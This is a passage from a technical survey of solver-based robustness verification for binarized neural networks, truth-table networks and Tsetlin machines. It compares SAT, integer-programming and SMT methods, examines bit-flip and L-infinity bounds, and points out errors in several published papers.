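Neither method is meant to make a network robust. For that, Jia and Rinard trained on attacked images, which again needs a substitute for the gradient that thresholds lack. The usual one passes the gradient through unchanged when the neuron's input r lies between −1 and 1 and blocks it otherwise. Adaptive gradient cancelling multiplies it by

1 − tanh²(αr)

instead. This factor is 1 at r = 0 and fades smoothly on both sides, faster for larger α. During training they picked the α that made the attack succeed most often, on the reasoning that a stronger attack is a sign of a more useful gradient.

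This better approximation, with an adaptive α, raised the provably robust share of CIFAR-10 images from 11% to 20% at a bound of 8/255, compared with 14.7% when α was fixed at 1. In the last ten rounds of training, the researchers also ran the solver on images where the gradient attack had failed, and trained on the attacks the solver found. That brought the share to 22.6%. Running the solver during training is practical only if it takes about a hundredth of a second per image.

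### The comparison with ordinary networks

For comparison, Jia and Rinard used published results for ordinary networks of the same shape, which Kai Xiao and colleagues had trained in 2019 to be easy to check. "Robust" in the table means correctly classified and proved robust. The time is the average per image, including writing the formula.

| Dataset and L-infinity bound | Size | BNN correct | BNN robust | BNN time | Ordinary correct | Ordinary robust | Ordinary undecided | Ordinary time |
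|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 97.4% | 89.3% | 0.02 s | 98.7% | 94.3% | 0.05% | 5 s |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 97.5% | 91.7% | 0.11 s | 99.0% | 95.6% | 0 | 157 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 94.3% | 66.4% | 0.01 s | 97.3% | 80.7% | 1.0% | 7 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 96.4% | 77.6% | 0.12 s | 97.5% | 59.6% | 24.1% | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 46.6% | 26.1% | 0.03 s | 61.1% | 45.9% | 1.9% | 66 s |
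| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 47.4% | 30.5% | 0.18 s | 61.4% | 41.4% | 9.6% | 366 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 37.8% | 18.9% | 0.03 s | 40.5% | 20.3% | 2.5% | 61 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 35.0% | 22.6% | 0.18 s | 42.8% | 19.8% | 5.4% | 422 s |

The checks of binarized neural networks (BNNs) were 338 to 2,441 times faster than those of ordinary networks, and none timed out. The two sets of times came from different machines, but that could explain only a small part of the gap. The BNN results are also exact for the network as it runs, whereas the checks of ordinary networks ignore floating-point rounding.

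Jia and Rinard describe the robustness of the two kinds of network as comparable in most cases, which overstates how well the BNNs do. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 2/255, the small BNN is provably robust on 26% of images and the ordinary network on 46%. The BNN leads in only two comparisons, and in both the undecided images could reverse the order. On MNIST with a bound of 0.3, for example, the large ordinary network's true figure is between 59.6% and 83.7%.

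Natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low, at 35%, mostly because of training for robustness at 8/255, which also limits the ordinary network to 42.8%. Without such training, the large BNN reached 63.2% with both BinMask and the threshold penalty.

Because the whole check consists of logic, it is easy to adapt to other properties. Jia and Rinard combined the small and large MNIST networks into a classifier that refuses to answer when they disagree. An attack must then make both networks choose the same wrong class, a condition that takes a few extra clauses to express. At a bound of 0.3, attacks succeeded on 17.2% of images, compared with 22.4% for the large network alone.

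### From L-infinity bounds to bit flips

All these results use L-infinity bounds, which the MNIST networks withstand partly by rounding their inputs. They round each pixel to a multiple of 0.61, which leaves three levels. A black pixel raised by 0.3 still rounds to 0, so no permitted change to the black background reaches the network. Rounding would not help against bit flips, because under a Hamming bound on black-and-white pixels, an attacker could turn any background pixel white.

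The solver applies directly to bit flips. Its four rules concern only the neurons, and the limit "at most k flips" is one more cardinality constraint that it can handle without a counter. Sparse weights should help too, because a flipped bit directly affects only the neurons that take it as input. The training would need more work, because gradient attacks that nudge every pixel would have to be replaced by attacks that flip a few bits. The solver could still supply examples where those attacks fail.

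Yang and colleagues built a solver that treats each neuron as one constraint, as their approximate counter does, and tested it on BNN questions that limit the number of flipped input bits. When every method had to produce proofs that a separate program could check, the solver was nine times faster than approaches based on clauses or pseudo-Boolean inequalities. It delivered checked proofs for 99% of the unsatisfiable questions, against 62% for the best earlier method. MiniSatCS cannot produce such proofs because standard proof formats have no step for a whole neuron. During development, the proofs also exposed a bug in how the new solver kept track of neurons.

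### Integer programming catches up

Integer programming had performed worse than SAT solving in 2017, but unlike EEV and sparse training, it works on networks not trained to be easy to check. Woojin Kim and James Luedtke improved the integer programming approach in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*.

An integer program describes a neuron with the same two inequalities that a pseudo-Boolean solver uses. The integer-programming solver first drops the requirement that variables be integers, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper limit on how far ahead a rival class's score can get. If the limit is not positive, the image is robust. Otherwise the solver picks a variable and repeats the calculation with it set to 0 and then to 1.

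The trouble is the large constant in front of y, which switches each inequality off when it should not apply. Such constraints are known as big-M constraints. For a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, they read

s ≥ 50y and s ≤ 49 + 51y,

where s is the number of agreements. With s = 49 the output should be 0, but a fractional y can be anything up to 0.98. After a few layers of such neurons the upper limit says almost nothing, and the solver has to split into thousands of cases.

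Earlier programs solved a separate problem for each of the nine rival classes. One of Kim and Luedtke's two changes was to add a variable for each rival, so that the solver can choose among them within a single problem. On their largest network, this cut the average time from 2,852 seconds to 711.

Before the full check, they also worked out which outputs each layer can produce, starting from the input. For each neuron, they computed the largest and smallest sum that the permitted inputs allow, and fixed the neuron's output if both sums gave the same output. For pairs of the remaining neurons, they checked whether any combination of outputs is impossible. If two neurons can never both output 1, for example, they added the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Each of these problems covers a single layer and contains no big-M constraint, so it is much easier than the full check. The results for one layer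 then narrow the possible inputs to the next.

On 445 test questions, these facts about the layers reduced the average number of cases from about 9,200 to 7 and the average time from 212 seconds to 26. The number of questions settled within an hour rose from 376 to 431. The next table shows the largest bound at which the program could prove an image robust, averaged over ten MNIST images.

| Hidden layers | One problem per rival | Single problem | Single problem with layer facts |
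|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 |
| 300, 200 | 1.60 | 5.45 | 6.28 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 5.55 | 6.35 | 7.35 |
| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 0.64 | 2.17 | 3.88 |

This bound limits the total change over all pixels, each of which ranges from 0 to 1, so it is much closer to a Hamming bound than an L-infinity bound is. A proof at 3.88 covers every change to three pixels, whatever their new values, as well as small changes spread over many pixels. The network in the last row has the same layer sizes as the one Narodytska and colleagues could not encode without removing most of its weights, but Kim and Luedtke left it dense. They did not run a SAT solver for comparison, so it is not known which method is faster on a dense network of this size. Narodytska and colleagues had found SAT solving more efficient on sparse networks.

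An appendix tests true bit flips, using black-and-white digits and networks that other researchers had trained. For a BNN with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, even the basic version, which solves one problem per rival class, settled all ten images at every limit from one to five flips. It took an average of 5 seconds at one flip and 65 seconds at five, where trying every input would take 28 days. Adding the tightest possible inequalities for each neuron, a method Han and Gómez had proposed in 2021, improved the upper bounds but slowed the check to about 1,200 seconds at five flips and left four images unsettled.

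### Partly binarized networks

Networks that mix binary layers with ordinary ones are hard to encode for a SAT solver. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extends Reluplex, a verification method for ReLU networks, to cover them. The extended method treats each sign function as two cases, an input below 0 and an input of at least 0, and uses linear programming to rule out cases before it splits.

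Amir and colleagues settled 203 of 300 questions about a partly binarized network for images of clothing, with a limit of two hours each. Proving robustness took 9 seconds on average and finding an attack took 1,318, though one might expect proofs to take longer. The network was only 71% accurate, and the bounds were again L-infinity. They also settled 458 of 500 questions about a fully binarized MNIST network, but half of those used a bound of 1 or more on pixels that range from 0 to 1, which lets any image become any other. They left a comparison with SAT solvers for later work.

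### Searching for flips in hardware

A newer BNN checker gives up proofs for speed. *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of flipped input bits and turns the question into a single quantity to minimise. Each broken rule, such as a neuron with the wrong output or one flip too many, adds a penalty. An Ising machine, a chip built to minimise this kind of sum, then changes one bit at a time whenever that lowers the total. At the start, lowering the chip's memory voltage adds random errors that help the search escape dead ends.

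The chip rarely has to find a perfect solution, because Vadlamani and colleagues take only the flip bits from its result, apply them to the image and run the real network. If the class changes and the number of flips is within the limit, the attack is valid, even if some neuron values in the chip's solution are wrong. They project that the search would converge 178 times faster than on a conventional processor and use power about 1,500 times more efficiently. But as with any search for attacks, failing to find one doesn't prove that the image is robust, so the chip can replace a SAT solver only for images that turn out not to be robust.

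## Classifiers built from logical rules, 2022 to 2023

Checking a BNN is hard mostly because its neurons sum many bits. A neuron that reads hundreds of bits requires either a large counter or a solver with built-in support for counting. Two groups avoided such neurons by using classifiers closer to logic. Benamira, Peyrin and Hooi (2022), in *Truth-Table Net*, built networks whose units read few enough bits to list every case. Przybysz and colleagues used the Tsetlin machine, which needs little translation because it learns AND-rules.

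### Filters as truth tables

A truth-table network (TTnet) is a convolutional network in which each filter multiplies its input bits by weights, adds the products and outputs 1 if the sum is above 0. The weights can be any real numbers, whereas a BNN restricts them to −1, 0 and +1 so that the sum becomes a count. Each TTnet filter takes at most nine input bits, so running it on every possible input (at most 2⁹ = 512) gives its complete truth table. The formula can then be built from this table without the weights.

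One filter in the paper reads four bits, x₀ to x₃, with weights 10, −1, 3 and −5. If x₀ is 1, the sum is at least 4, so the filter outputs 1. If x₀ is 0, the sum is positive only when x₂ is 1 and x₃ is 0. The value of x₁ never matters. The 16 rows of the table therefore reduce to

y = x₀ ∨ (x₂ ∧ ¬x₃),

which takes four clauses:

(y ∨ ¬x₀) ∧ (y ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬y ∨ x₀ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬y ∨ x₀ ∨ ¬x₃)

The limit of nine bits is necessary because each extra input doubles the number of rows in the table, and 27 inputs would require 134 million rows. Benamira and colleagues also trained a version with 48 inputs per filter on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It reached 45.9% accuracy, but they could not turn it into clauses.

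Filters in ordinary networks take far more than nine bits as input. A 2-by-2 filter over 32 channels (the outputs of 32 earlier filters) takes 128. A TTnet divides the channels into groups and connects each filter to only one group, so with 16 groups the same filter takes eight bits. Each unit first computes eight intermediate values from its input bits and then combines them into one output, which makes up for some of the lost capacity. The intermediate values can be real numbers, since the truth table only records the unit's input and output bits. In one test on CIFAR-10, this step raised accuracy from 28% to 47%.

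Small filters still reduce accuracy on harder images. Without robustness training, the TTnet classified 98.35% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 98.49% for an ordinary network of similar shape. On CIFAR-10, it reached 54.1%, compared with 66.2% for the ordinary network and 53.5% for a BNN.

### Results against BNNs

Benamira and colleagues also use the truth tables to find filters whose output the permitted change cannot affect. Before writing the formula, they mark each input bit as 0, 1 or unknown, depending on whether the change can flip it, and then look up each filter's output. In the example above, the filter outputs 1 whenever x₀ is 1, so if x₀ is known to be 1, the filter is constant and drops out of the formula even if the other three bits are unknown. For MNIST with an L-infinity bound of 0.3, the remaining formula averaged about 4,000 clauses and 1,000 variables, compared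 with 21,000 clauses and 48,000 variables for Jia and Rinard's BNN.

The table compares the two kinds of network. "Robust" again means correctly classified and proved robust, and the time is the average per image.

| Dataset and L-infinity bound | TTnet correct | TTnet robust | TTnet time | BNN correct | BNN robust | BNN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.3% | 97.1% | 0.37 s | 97.5% | 91.7% | 0.11 s |
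| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.4% | 86.2% | 0.56 s | 96.4% | 77.6% | 0.12 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.2% | 34.3% | 0.29 s | 37.8% | 32.2% | 0.02 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.1% | 23.1% | 0.39 s | 35.0% | 22.6% | 0.18 s |

The TTnets are robust on a larger share of images in every row. The difference is clear on MNIST and is half a percentage point in the last row. However, the best ordinary network in Jia and Rinard's comparison was provably robust on 45.9% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255.

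The smaller formulas were faster to solve but did not make the whole check faster. On MNIST at 0.3, a general-purpose solver took 0.0008 seconds for a TTnet, compared with the 0.242 seconds Jia and Rinard had reported for their BNN with the same solver. The whole TTnet check took 0.56 seconds, almost all of it spent preparing the formula. Better code could probably speed up this preparation.

The higher robustness comes from the network itself, since an exact encoding cannot make a classifier more robust. Benamira and colleagues trained a BNN with the same layout and training method as the TTnet, and it was robust on 49.5% of MNIST digits at 0.3, compared with 80.4% for the TTnet. Each figure comes from a single training run.

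Explicit formulas also make it possible to edit a trained filter. Benamira and colleagues randomly deleted some of the AND-terms they suspected of overfitting, which raised the robust share on CIFAR-10 from 22.79% to 23.08%. That is 29 more images in 10,000, too few to show much. The paper is also inconsistent about which terms are suspect, since its rule selects short terms but its explanation attributes overfitting to long ones.

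All of these results use L-infinity bounds. With a limit on bit flips, any pixel could change, so every input bit would start as unknown and few filters would drop out. The layout would still help by limiting how many values each flip can affect. In the mid-sized MNIST model, each of the 2,352 values that reach the last layer depends on a 7-by-7 patch of pixels, and neighbouring patches start four pixels apart. A pixel lies in at most four patches, and each patch produces 48 values, so one flip can affect at most 192 of the 2,352 values.

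### Rules that vote

Granmo (2018), in *The Tsetlin Machine*, introduced a classifier that consists of AND-rules over the input bits and their negations. Half of the rules vote for a class and half vote against it, and each rule votes only when all its conditions hold. (Papers on Tsetlin machines call these rules "clauses", which is confusing next to the clauses of a CNF formula.)

The Tsetlin machine learns its rules with Tsetlin automata, which the Soviet scientist M. L. Tsetlin developed in the early 1960s. Each rule has one automaton for every input bit and one for every negated bit. Each automaton is a counter that runs from 1 to 2N, and the rule includes its bit or negated bit only when the counter is above N. A reward moves the counter away from the middle of the range, while a penalty moves it towards the middle and eventually across.

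Training uses two kinds of feedback. One makes a rule fit patterns common in the class it votes for. The other acts when a rule votes for its class on an example from a different class, and pushes the rule to include a condition that the example fails. A setting called s controls how readily rules add conditions, with higher values giving longer rules.

With more than two classes, each class has its own separately trained machine. The classifier predicts the class whose machine has the largest number of votes for minus votes against. A trained machine contains no real numbers, so it needs none of the rounding that BNN neurons require.

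### Encoding the vote

Przybysz and colleagues give each rule a variable that is true when all its conditions hold. Two sequential counters add up the votes, one for the n/2 positive rules and one for the n/2 negative rules. The output variable o is true when there are at least as many positive votes as negative votes, which is encoded as the condition that, for every j, having at least j negative votes implies having at least j positive votes.

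The paper's example has two input bits and four rules. The positive rules are x₁ ∧ x₂ and ¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, and the negative rules are x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ and ¬x₁ ∧ x₂. Exactly one rule votes on each input, and the machine outputs "positive" when the two bits are equal. Flipping either bit always changes the class, so every input has radius 1.

The rules themselves are cheap to encode, since a rule with m conditions needs m + 1 clauses. The vote counters are much larger. Each has a running total for every pair of a rule and a possible count, so doubling the number of rules makes the counters four times as large:

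| Rules per machine | Variables in the two vote counters | Clauses in the two vote counters |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 125,000 | 0.5 million |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 2 million |
| 2,000 | 2 million | 8 million |

The most accurate Tsetlin machine in the paper reaches 99.3% on MNIST with 8,000 rules. Its counters would need 32 million variables per digit, and Przybysz and colleagues did not try to check its robustness.

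A more compact encoding exists. The positive side has at least as many votes as the negative side exactly when

(positive rules that vote) + (negative rules that do not vote) ≥ n/2.

The vote is a single reified cardinality constraint over n literals, the same kind as a BNN neuron. A solver that handles such constraints directly, like Jia and Rinard's MiniSatCS, would not need running totals for the vote. Przybysz and colleagues tried MiniSatCS, but it ran out of memory, so they used the standard SAT solver Glucose instead.

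The same approach covers decision trees, though a single tree over bits doesn't need a solver. Its radius is the smallest number of tests the input fails on any path to a leaf with a different class. In a forest of trees that vote, each path is an AND-rule, and the vote is again a count.

### Errors in the printed formulas

Several formulas in the paper are wrong as printed. For example, the definition of the classifier assigns a tied vote to the negative class, but the encoding assigns it to the positive class. If a program takes a tied input's original class from the definition, the solver then searches for flips that make the class positive. The encoding already makes it positive, so the solver would report an attack with no flips. The script that Przybysz and colleagues published for their digit experiment, *Robustness_check.py*, avoids this by counting ties as positive throughout.

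Setting the flip limit to zero catches such errors, because the formula should then always be unsatisfiable. The paper's worked example would fail this test because it treats the input 00 as negative, while the two-bit machine above classifies it as positive.

The misplaced negation in the limit on flips is a more serious error, because a solver can exceed the limit by setting one running total incorrectly. For example, the four-bit classifier (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄) is 1-robust at 1111. With a limit of one flip, a solver could set e₁ to true and t(1, 1) to false, then flip x₃ as well and report an attack. The published code in *robustness_utils_new.py* negates only the final total, so this error does not affect the experiments.

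Przybysz and colleagues also give a formula for a set of inputs that is meant to be satisfiable when at least a given share of them are k-robust, but it is satisfiable for any classifier. It has a variable cᵢ for each input, which is supposed to be true when input i is robust. Robustness must hold for all permitted sets of flips, but a SAT solver looks for only one assignment. The solver can choose zero flips for every input, so no class changes and every cᵢ can be true. Stating the property in one formula requires a "for all", which plain SAT does not have. It is easier to check each input separately and count the robust ones, as Przybysz and colleagues did in their experiments.

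The formula for testing whether two machines always agree has a similar flaw. It compares the entire encodings, including their counters, so a wrong running total in one can make two identical machines seem different. The correct check is whether the two outputs can differ when both encodings hold. The paper's formula for comparing two machines around a single input uses this check.

### Digits

Przybysz and colleagues trained Tsetlin machines of three sizes on black-and-white MNIST digits and tested 200 images, allowing up to 300 seconds for each check. The time is the average they reported for images where the check reached an answer.

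| Rules per digit | Test accuracy | Flips allowed | Settled | Robust | Not robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 97.41% | 1 | 200 | 171 | 29 | 0.92 s |
| 500 | 97.41% | 3 | 162 | 45 | 117 | 26 s |
| 500 | 97.41% | 5 | 124 | 0 | 124 | 71 s |
| 1,000 | 98.22% | 1 | 200 | 184 | 16 | 2.81 s |
| 1,000 | 98.22% | 3 | 57 | 29 | 28 | 106 s |
| 1,000 | 98.22% | 5 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 269 s |
| 2,000 | 98.25% | 1 | 200 | 184 | 16 | 13.85 s |
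| 2,000 | 98.25% | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 258 s |
| 2,000 | 98.25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over 300 s |

Increasing the number of rules from 1,000 to 2,000 raised accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points and did not change the number of images robust to one flip. The one-flip check took five times as long, and the three-flip check nearly always timed out.

The unsettled images include some that earlier answers had already decided. For the largest model, the solver found one-flip attacks on 16 images. Each of these attacks is also permitted when the limit is three flips, yet the three-flip check found attacks on only two images. Carrying the one-flip results over shows that between 5 and 184 of the 200 images are 3-robust, whereas the three-flip check alone leaves the upper end at 198. For the model with 1,000 rules, the five-flip check found 12 attacks when 28 were already known. (This assumes that all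 three limits were tested on the same images, as they are in the published script.)

At one flip, trying all 785 inputs is much faster than using the solver, even for the largest model, which has 20,000 rules across the ten digits. Each rule fits in 25 machine words of 64 bits, so checking all the inputs takes about 400 million simple operations, or roughly a tenth of a second on one processor core. The table lists 13.85 seconds for the solver, but the script divides each image's total solving time by ten, the number of digits. If the table uses the divided times, the solver actually took about 139 seconds per image.

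At three flips, the same plain loop would need almost four hours per image for the largest model and about an hour for the smallest. The solver was useful for the smallest model, where it settled 162 of the 200 images in far less time.

The script checks the ten machines one at a time and counts an image as robust only if no machine's yes-or-no output changes. This is slightly different from checking whether the predicted digit changes. Suppose the machine for 7 has a surplus of 40 votes and a flip moves the surplus of the machine for 1 from −1 to +1. The prediction is still 7, but the image counts as not robust. An image can also count as robust even though a flip changes the predicted digit. If the machines for 7 and 1 both output yes with surpluses of 5 and 4, a flip can reverse their order without changing either output. When exactly one machine outputs yes, a "robust" result does guarantee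 that the digit stays the same.

The published scripts may differ from those used to produce the table. The paper describes a conversion to black and white that adapts to each part of the image, but *MNIST_preprocess.py* uses a fixed cut-off, at grey level 75 for training images and 150 for test images. The code sets the solver's time limit to 600 seconds, not 300.

### Film reviews

The IMDB experiment used two machines, each with 1,000 rules, and 100 reviews that both classified correctly. Setting s to 20 in the first machine gave an average rule length of 225 conditions and a test accuracy of 76.65%, while setting s to 2 in the second gave 173 conditions and 82.53%.

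| Flips allowed | Long rules: settled | Robust | Time | Short rules: settled | Robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 36 | 43 s | 100 | 56 | 11 s |
| 3 | 54 | 0 | 234 s | 83 | 17 | 70 s |
| 5 | 49 | 0 | 218 s | 83 | 8 | 65 s |

These are the paper's best results for SAT solving. Each review has about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ variants within five flips, too many to check one by one in a loop. For eight reviews, the solver proved that no variant within five flips changes the class.

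They also show that adding or deleting a single word is enough to change the class of at least 62 of the 100 reviews with the first machine and 44 with the second. Long rules make this likely. A rule with some 200 conditions stops voting when any one of them fails, and if many rules require the same word to be absent, adding that word stops them all from voting.

Przybysz and colleagues attribute the second machine's greater robustness to its lower s, an effect they expected from earlier work on Tsetlin machines. This is plausible, but they compared only one machine of each kind, and the second was also more accurate.

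They then compared pairs of machines. Two machines are k-similar at a review if their outputs match on the review and on every variant within k flips. Both machines in the second pair below were trained with the same settings, s = 2.

| Pair of machines | Flips allowed | Settled | Not settled | Reported as similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 20 and s = 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 93 |
| s = 20 and s = 2 | 1 | 93 | 7 | 43 |
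| s = 20 and s = 2 | 3 | 59 | 41 | 41 |
| both s = 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99 |
| both s = 2 | 1 | 74 | 26 | 70 |
| both s = 2 | 3 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

The results at three flips are suspicious because, for both pairs, the number of reviews counted as similar equals the number that the solver failed to settle. The similarity check in *robustness_utils_new.py* records "similar" when the solver runs out of time and returns no answer, which could explain the match. Most likely, then, the solver found a disagreement in every case it settled at three flips.

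If the same error affects the one-flip results, the first pair is similar on 36 to 43 reviews and the second on 44 to 70. The paper's conclusion that machines with the same settings agree more often would still hold, but only narrowly.

### The comparison with a BNN

Przybysz and colleagues also compared a Tsetlin machine with the 2017 BNN of Narodytska and colleagues on MNIST-back-image, which has pictures behind the digits. They used the same solver and time limit. The percentages are shares of the settled images.

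| Bound | Tsetlin machine: settled | Robust | Share | BNN: settled | Robust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 145 | 72.5% | 191 | 138 | 72.25% |
| 3 | 116 | 14 | 12.1% | 107 | 20 | 18.7% |
| 5 | 34 | 0 | 0% | 104 | 3 | 2.9% |

From these figures they conclude that the two models may be about equally robust. They added in a July 2023 revision of the paper that "more tests are needed". More tests of this kind would not help, because the bounds measure different things. For the Tsetlin machine, a bound of 1 allows one pixel to change between black and white. For the BNN, it allows every pixel to change by one grey level out of 255.

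Neither condition implies the other, because the BNN's result covers any combination of flips but only among pixels close to their cut-offs, while the Tsetlin machine's result covers a flip of any pixel but only one at a time. The 72.5% and 72.25% figures are close by coincidence.

The percentages would be unreliable even with matching bounds, because they leave out the unsettled images. At a bound of 3, the Tsetlin machine's true share is between 7% and 49% and the BNN's is between 10% and 56.5%, so we can't tell from the reported 12.1% and 18.7% which is higher. The tests also used different images, and the BNN was tested only on images it had classified correctly.

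A fair comparison would convert the images to black and white once, give both classifiers the same bits and allow the same number of flips. The BNN encoding can limit the number of flips, but Przybysz and colleagues could not run it because the code for the 2017 experiment was not public.

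## From one input to all inputs, 2023 to 2025

A proof that 184 of 200 digits withstand one flip leaves the 201st digit open. Such proofs concern local robustness, meaning robustness around one given input. People who deploy a classifier rarely know its inputs in advance, so they would prefer a guarantee that covers all of them. A classifier f is globally k-robust if

f(x) = f(x′) for all x and x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ k,

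or in other words, if it is k-robust at every possible input.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, call this a 2-safety property, because a counterexample consists of two runs of the classifier. A local check starts from a known input with a known class, so its formula contains the classifier only once. In a global check both inputs are unknown, so the formula needs two copies. The search for a counterexample is still in NP, since running the classifier on both inputs is enough to confirm one, and a plain SAT solver can therefore handle it.

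### A walk between two classes

If every bit string counts as an input, no classifier that uses at least two classes is globally 1-robust. Given two inputs from different classes, we can turn one into the other by flipping the bits in which they differ, one at a time. At least one of these flips must change the class, and the strings just before and just after that flip both have radius 1.

For the four-bit classifier (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄), a walk from 1111 to 0000 looks like this:

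| Input | 1111 | 0111 | 0011 | 0001 | 0000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The class changes between 0011 and 0001. The input 1111 is still 1-robust, as the solver proved earlier.

A binary search along the walk finds such a pair without a solver. It runs the classifier on the string at the midpoint. That string's class differs from that of at least one end, so the search keeps the half between them and repeats. For two black-and-white MNIST images, it takes at most ten runs of the classifier to find a pair that differ in one pixel.

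The argument can fail if some bit strings are not valid inputs, because the walk may have to pass through them. For example, if every feature is a category encoded as a row of bits with exactly one 1, every classifier is globally 1-robust because no two valid inputs are one flip apart.

### Thirteen binarized networks

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove the same result for real-valued inputs. On a line between two points of different classes, the class must change somewhere, and points on either side of the change can be arbitrarily close together, so the result holds for every bound above zero. For discrete inputs, they note that it holds once the bound lets at least one feature change.

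They also tested 13 of the BNNs that Jia and Rinard had used. Their formula contains two copies of the network and requires the copies to output different classes. They ran it with a 600-second limit on RoundingSat, a pseudo-Boolean solver that had done slightly better than SAT solvers in early trials. One test let a single input value change, and the other, an L-infinity test, let every value move by one level of the network's rounding. The solver found a counterexample every time.

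| Dataset | Networks | Time, one value changes | Time, every value may move one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 0.24 to 31 s | 0.13 to 1.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 1.6 to 158 s | 1.0 to 34 s |

The walk guarantees these counterexamples, so the experiment only measures how long a solver takes to find them. Repeatedly halving the walk would find them faster. The results also don't show that the networks are bad at recognising digits or photographs, because the formula doesn't require either input to resemble a real image. Both may look like static.

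### What local checks are still worth

Researchers usually run local checks on samples from a dataset, as in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network checkers. Izza and Marques-Silva argue that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so" and that efforts to establish local robustness are misguided.

This is right about whole classifiers but wrong about individual inputs. Passing at some sampled points doesn't show that a whole classifier is robust, but a proof that 1111 is 1-robust remains true even though 0011 is not 1-robust. In their own example, a classifier with one real-valued input switches class at about 0.6946, but it is still robust at 0.7 for any bound below 0.0054.

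Local results on a random sample also support a statistical claim. If 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen test images are 1-robust, the share among all images from the same source is probably between 88% and 92%. Izza and Marques-Silva accept that sampling can give probabilistic guarantees, but object that future inputs may come from a different source. The results are still useful, but this objection is a good reason to treat them with caution.

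Running a local check on every input as it arrives can protect against attacks even when the original input is unknown. Suppose an attacker changes the class of x by flipping at most k bits, which gives x′. The original x is then within k flips of x′ and has a different class, so x′ is not k-robust. A system that rejects every input that isn't k-robust will therefore reject x′.

However, it also refuses unaltered inputs with a small radius. With a limit of one flip, the more robust of the two Tsetlin machines for film reviews would have refused 44 of the 100 test reviews. The check also has to be fast. For the BNNs that Jia and Rinard trained for checking, it took at most 0.2 seconds per image on average under L-infinity bounds, which would be acceptable for many uses. For the largest Tsetlin machine for digits, it took at least 14 seconds at one flip.

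Klas Leino and colleagues built refusal into the network in 2021. Their GloRo networks have an extra class, which they output when the two highest scores are too close together, so no solver has to run. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, describes this kind of guarantee as a margin between the regions of different classes. For bit strings, the margin consists of refused inputs. If accepted inputs of different classes are always more than k flips apart, any path from one class to another that flips one bit at a time crosses at least k refused inputs in a row.

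### Explanations from the same solver

Izza and Marques-Silva propose using these solvers to explain individual predictions rather than to certify robustness. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input bits whose values guarantee the predicted class, whatever values the other bits take. The image described earlier, in which three white pixels forced a network to output 0, illustrates such a guarantee.

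The simplest algorithm starts with all bits fixed and tries to free them one by one. After freeing a bit, it runs the solver to see whether the freed bits can now change the class. If they can, it fixes that bit again. For the four-bit classifier at 1111:

| Bit to free | Can the freed bits change the class? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | No, x₃ and x₄ are still 1 | x₁ stays free |
| x₂ | No, for the same reason | x₂ stays free |
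| x₃ | Yes, for example 0001 | x₃ is fixed again |
| x₄ | Yes, for example 0010 | x₄ is fixed again |

The explanation is {x₃, x₄}, meaning the class is 1 because both of these bits are 1. Trying the bits in another order can give {x₁, x₂} instead. Each bit takes one solver call, so an MNIST image takes 784.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of bits that can change the class while all the others stay fixed. At 1111 there are four, which are the two-flip attacks found earlier: {x₁, x₃}, {x₁, x₄}, {x₂, x₃} and {x₂, x₄}. The smallest contrastive explanation is a smallest set of flips that changes the class, so its size always equals the robustness radius.

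So explanations reuse robustness checks rather than replace them. Every solver call in the algorithm is a local robustness check with some bits held fixed, and its answer is useful only if local robustness results are meaningful.

### Stability for confident answers

Near a boundary between classes, a classifier ought to be unsure. The 2024 paper by Athavale and colleagues therefore requires stability only where the classifier is confident, an idea they took from earlier work on rule-based security classifiers. Their condition, for a confidence threshold κ, is

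if x and x′ are close and conf(x) > κ, then f(x) = f(x′).

Two neighbouring inputs may now have different classes as long as the classifier is unsure about both. The walk between classes still crosses a boundary, but it no longer has to produce a counterexample.

For instance, suppose a five-bit classifier outputs 1 when at least three bits are 1. Each 1 is a vote for class 1, each 0 is a vote for class 0, and confidence is the winning class's lead. The lead can be 1, 3 or 5, and each flip changes the difference between the two counts by 2. The table shows the smallest lead that guarantees an unchanged class.

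| Flips allowed | Smallest safe lead | Inputs with at least that lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 of 32 |
| 1 | 3 | 12 of 32 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 of 32 |
| 3 | none | 0 of 32 |

With three flips, the condition holds only if the threshold is higher than any lead the classifier can reach. No input then counts as confident, so the condition is vacuously true.

Athavale and colleagues applied the definition to ordinary ReLU networks. They measured confidence with softmax, which uses exponentials to turn class scores into probabilities, and had to approximate it for the solver. Their method handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs.

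### Two copies of a logic gate network

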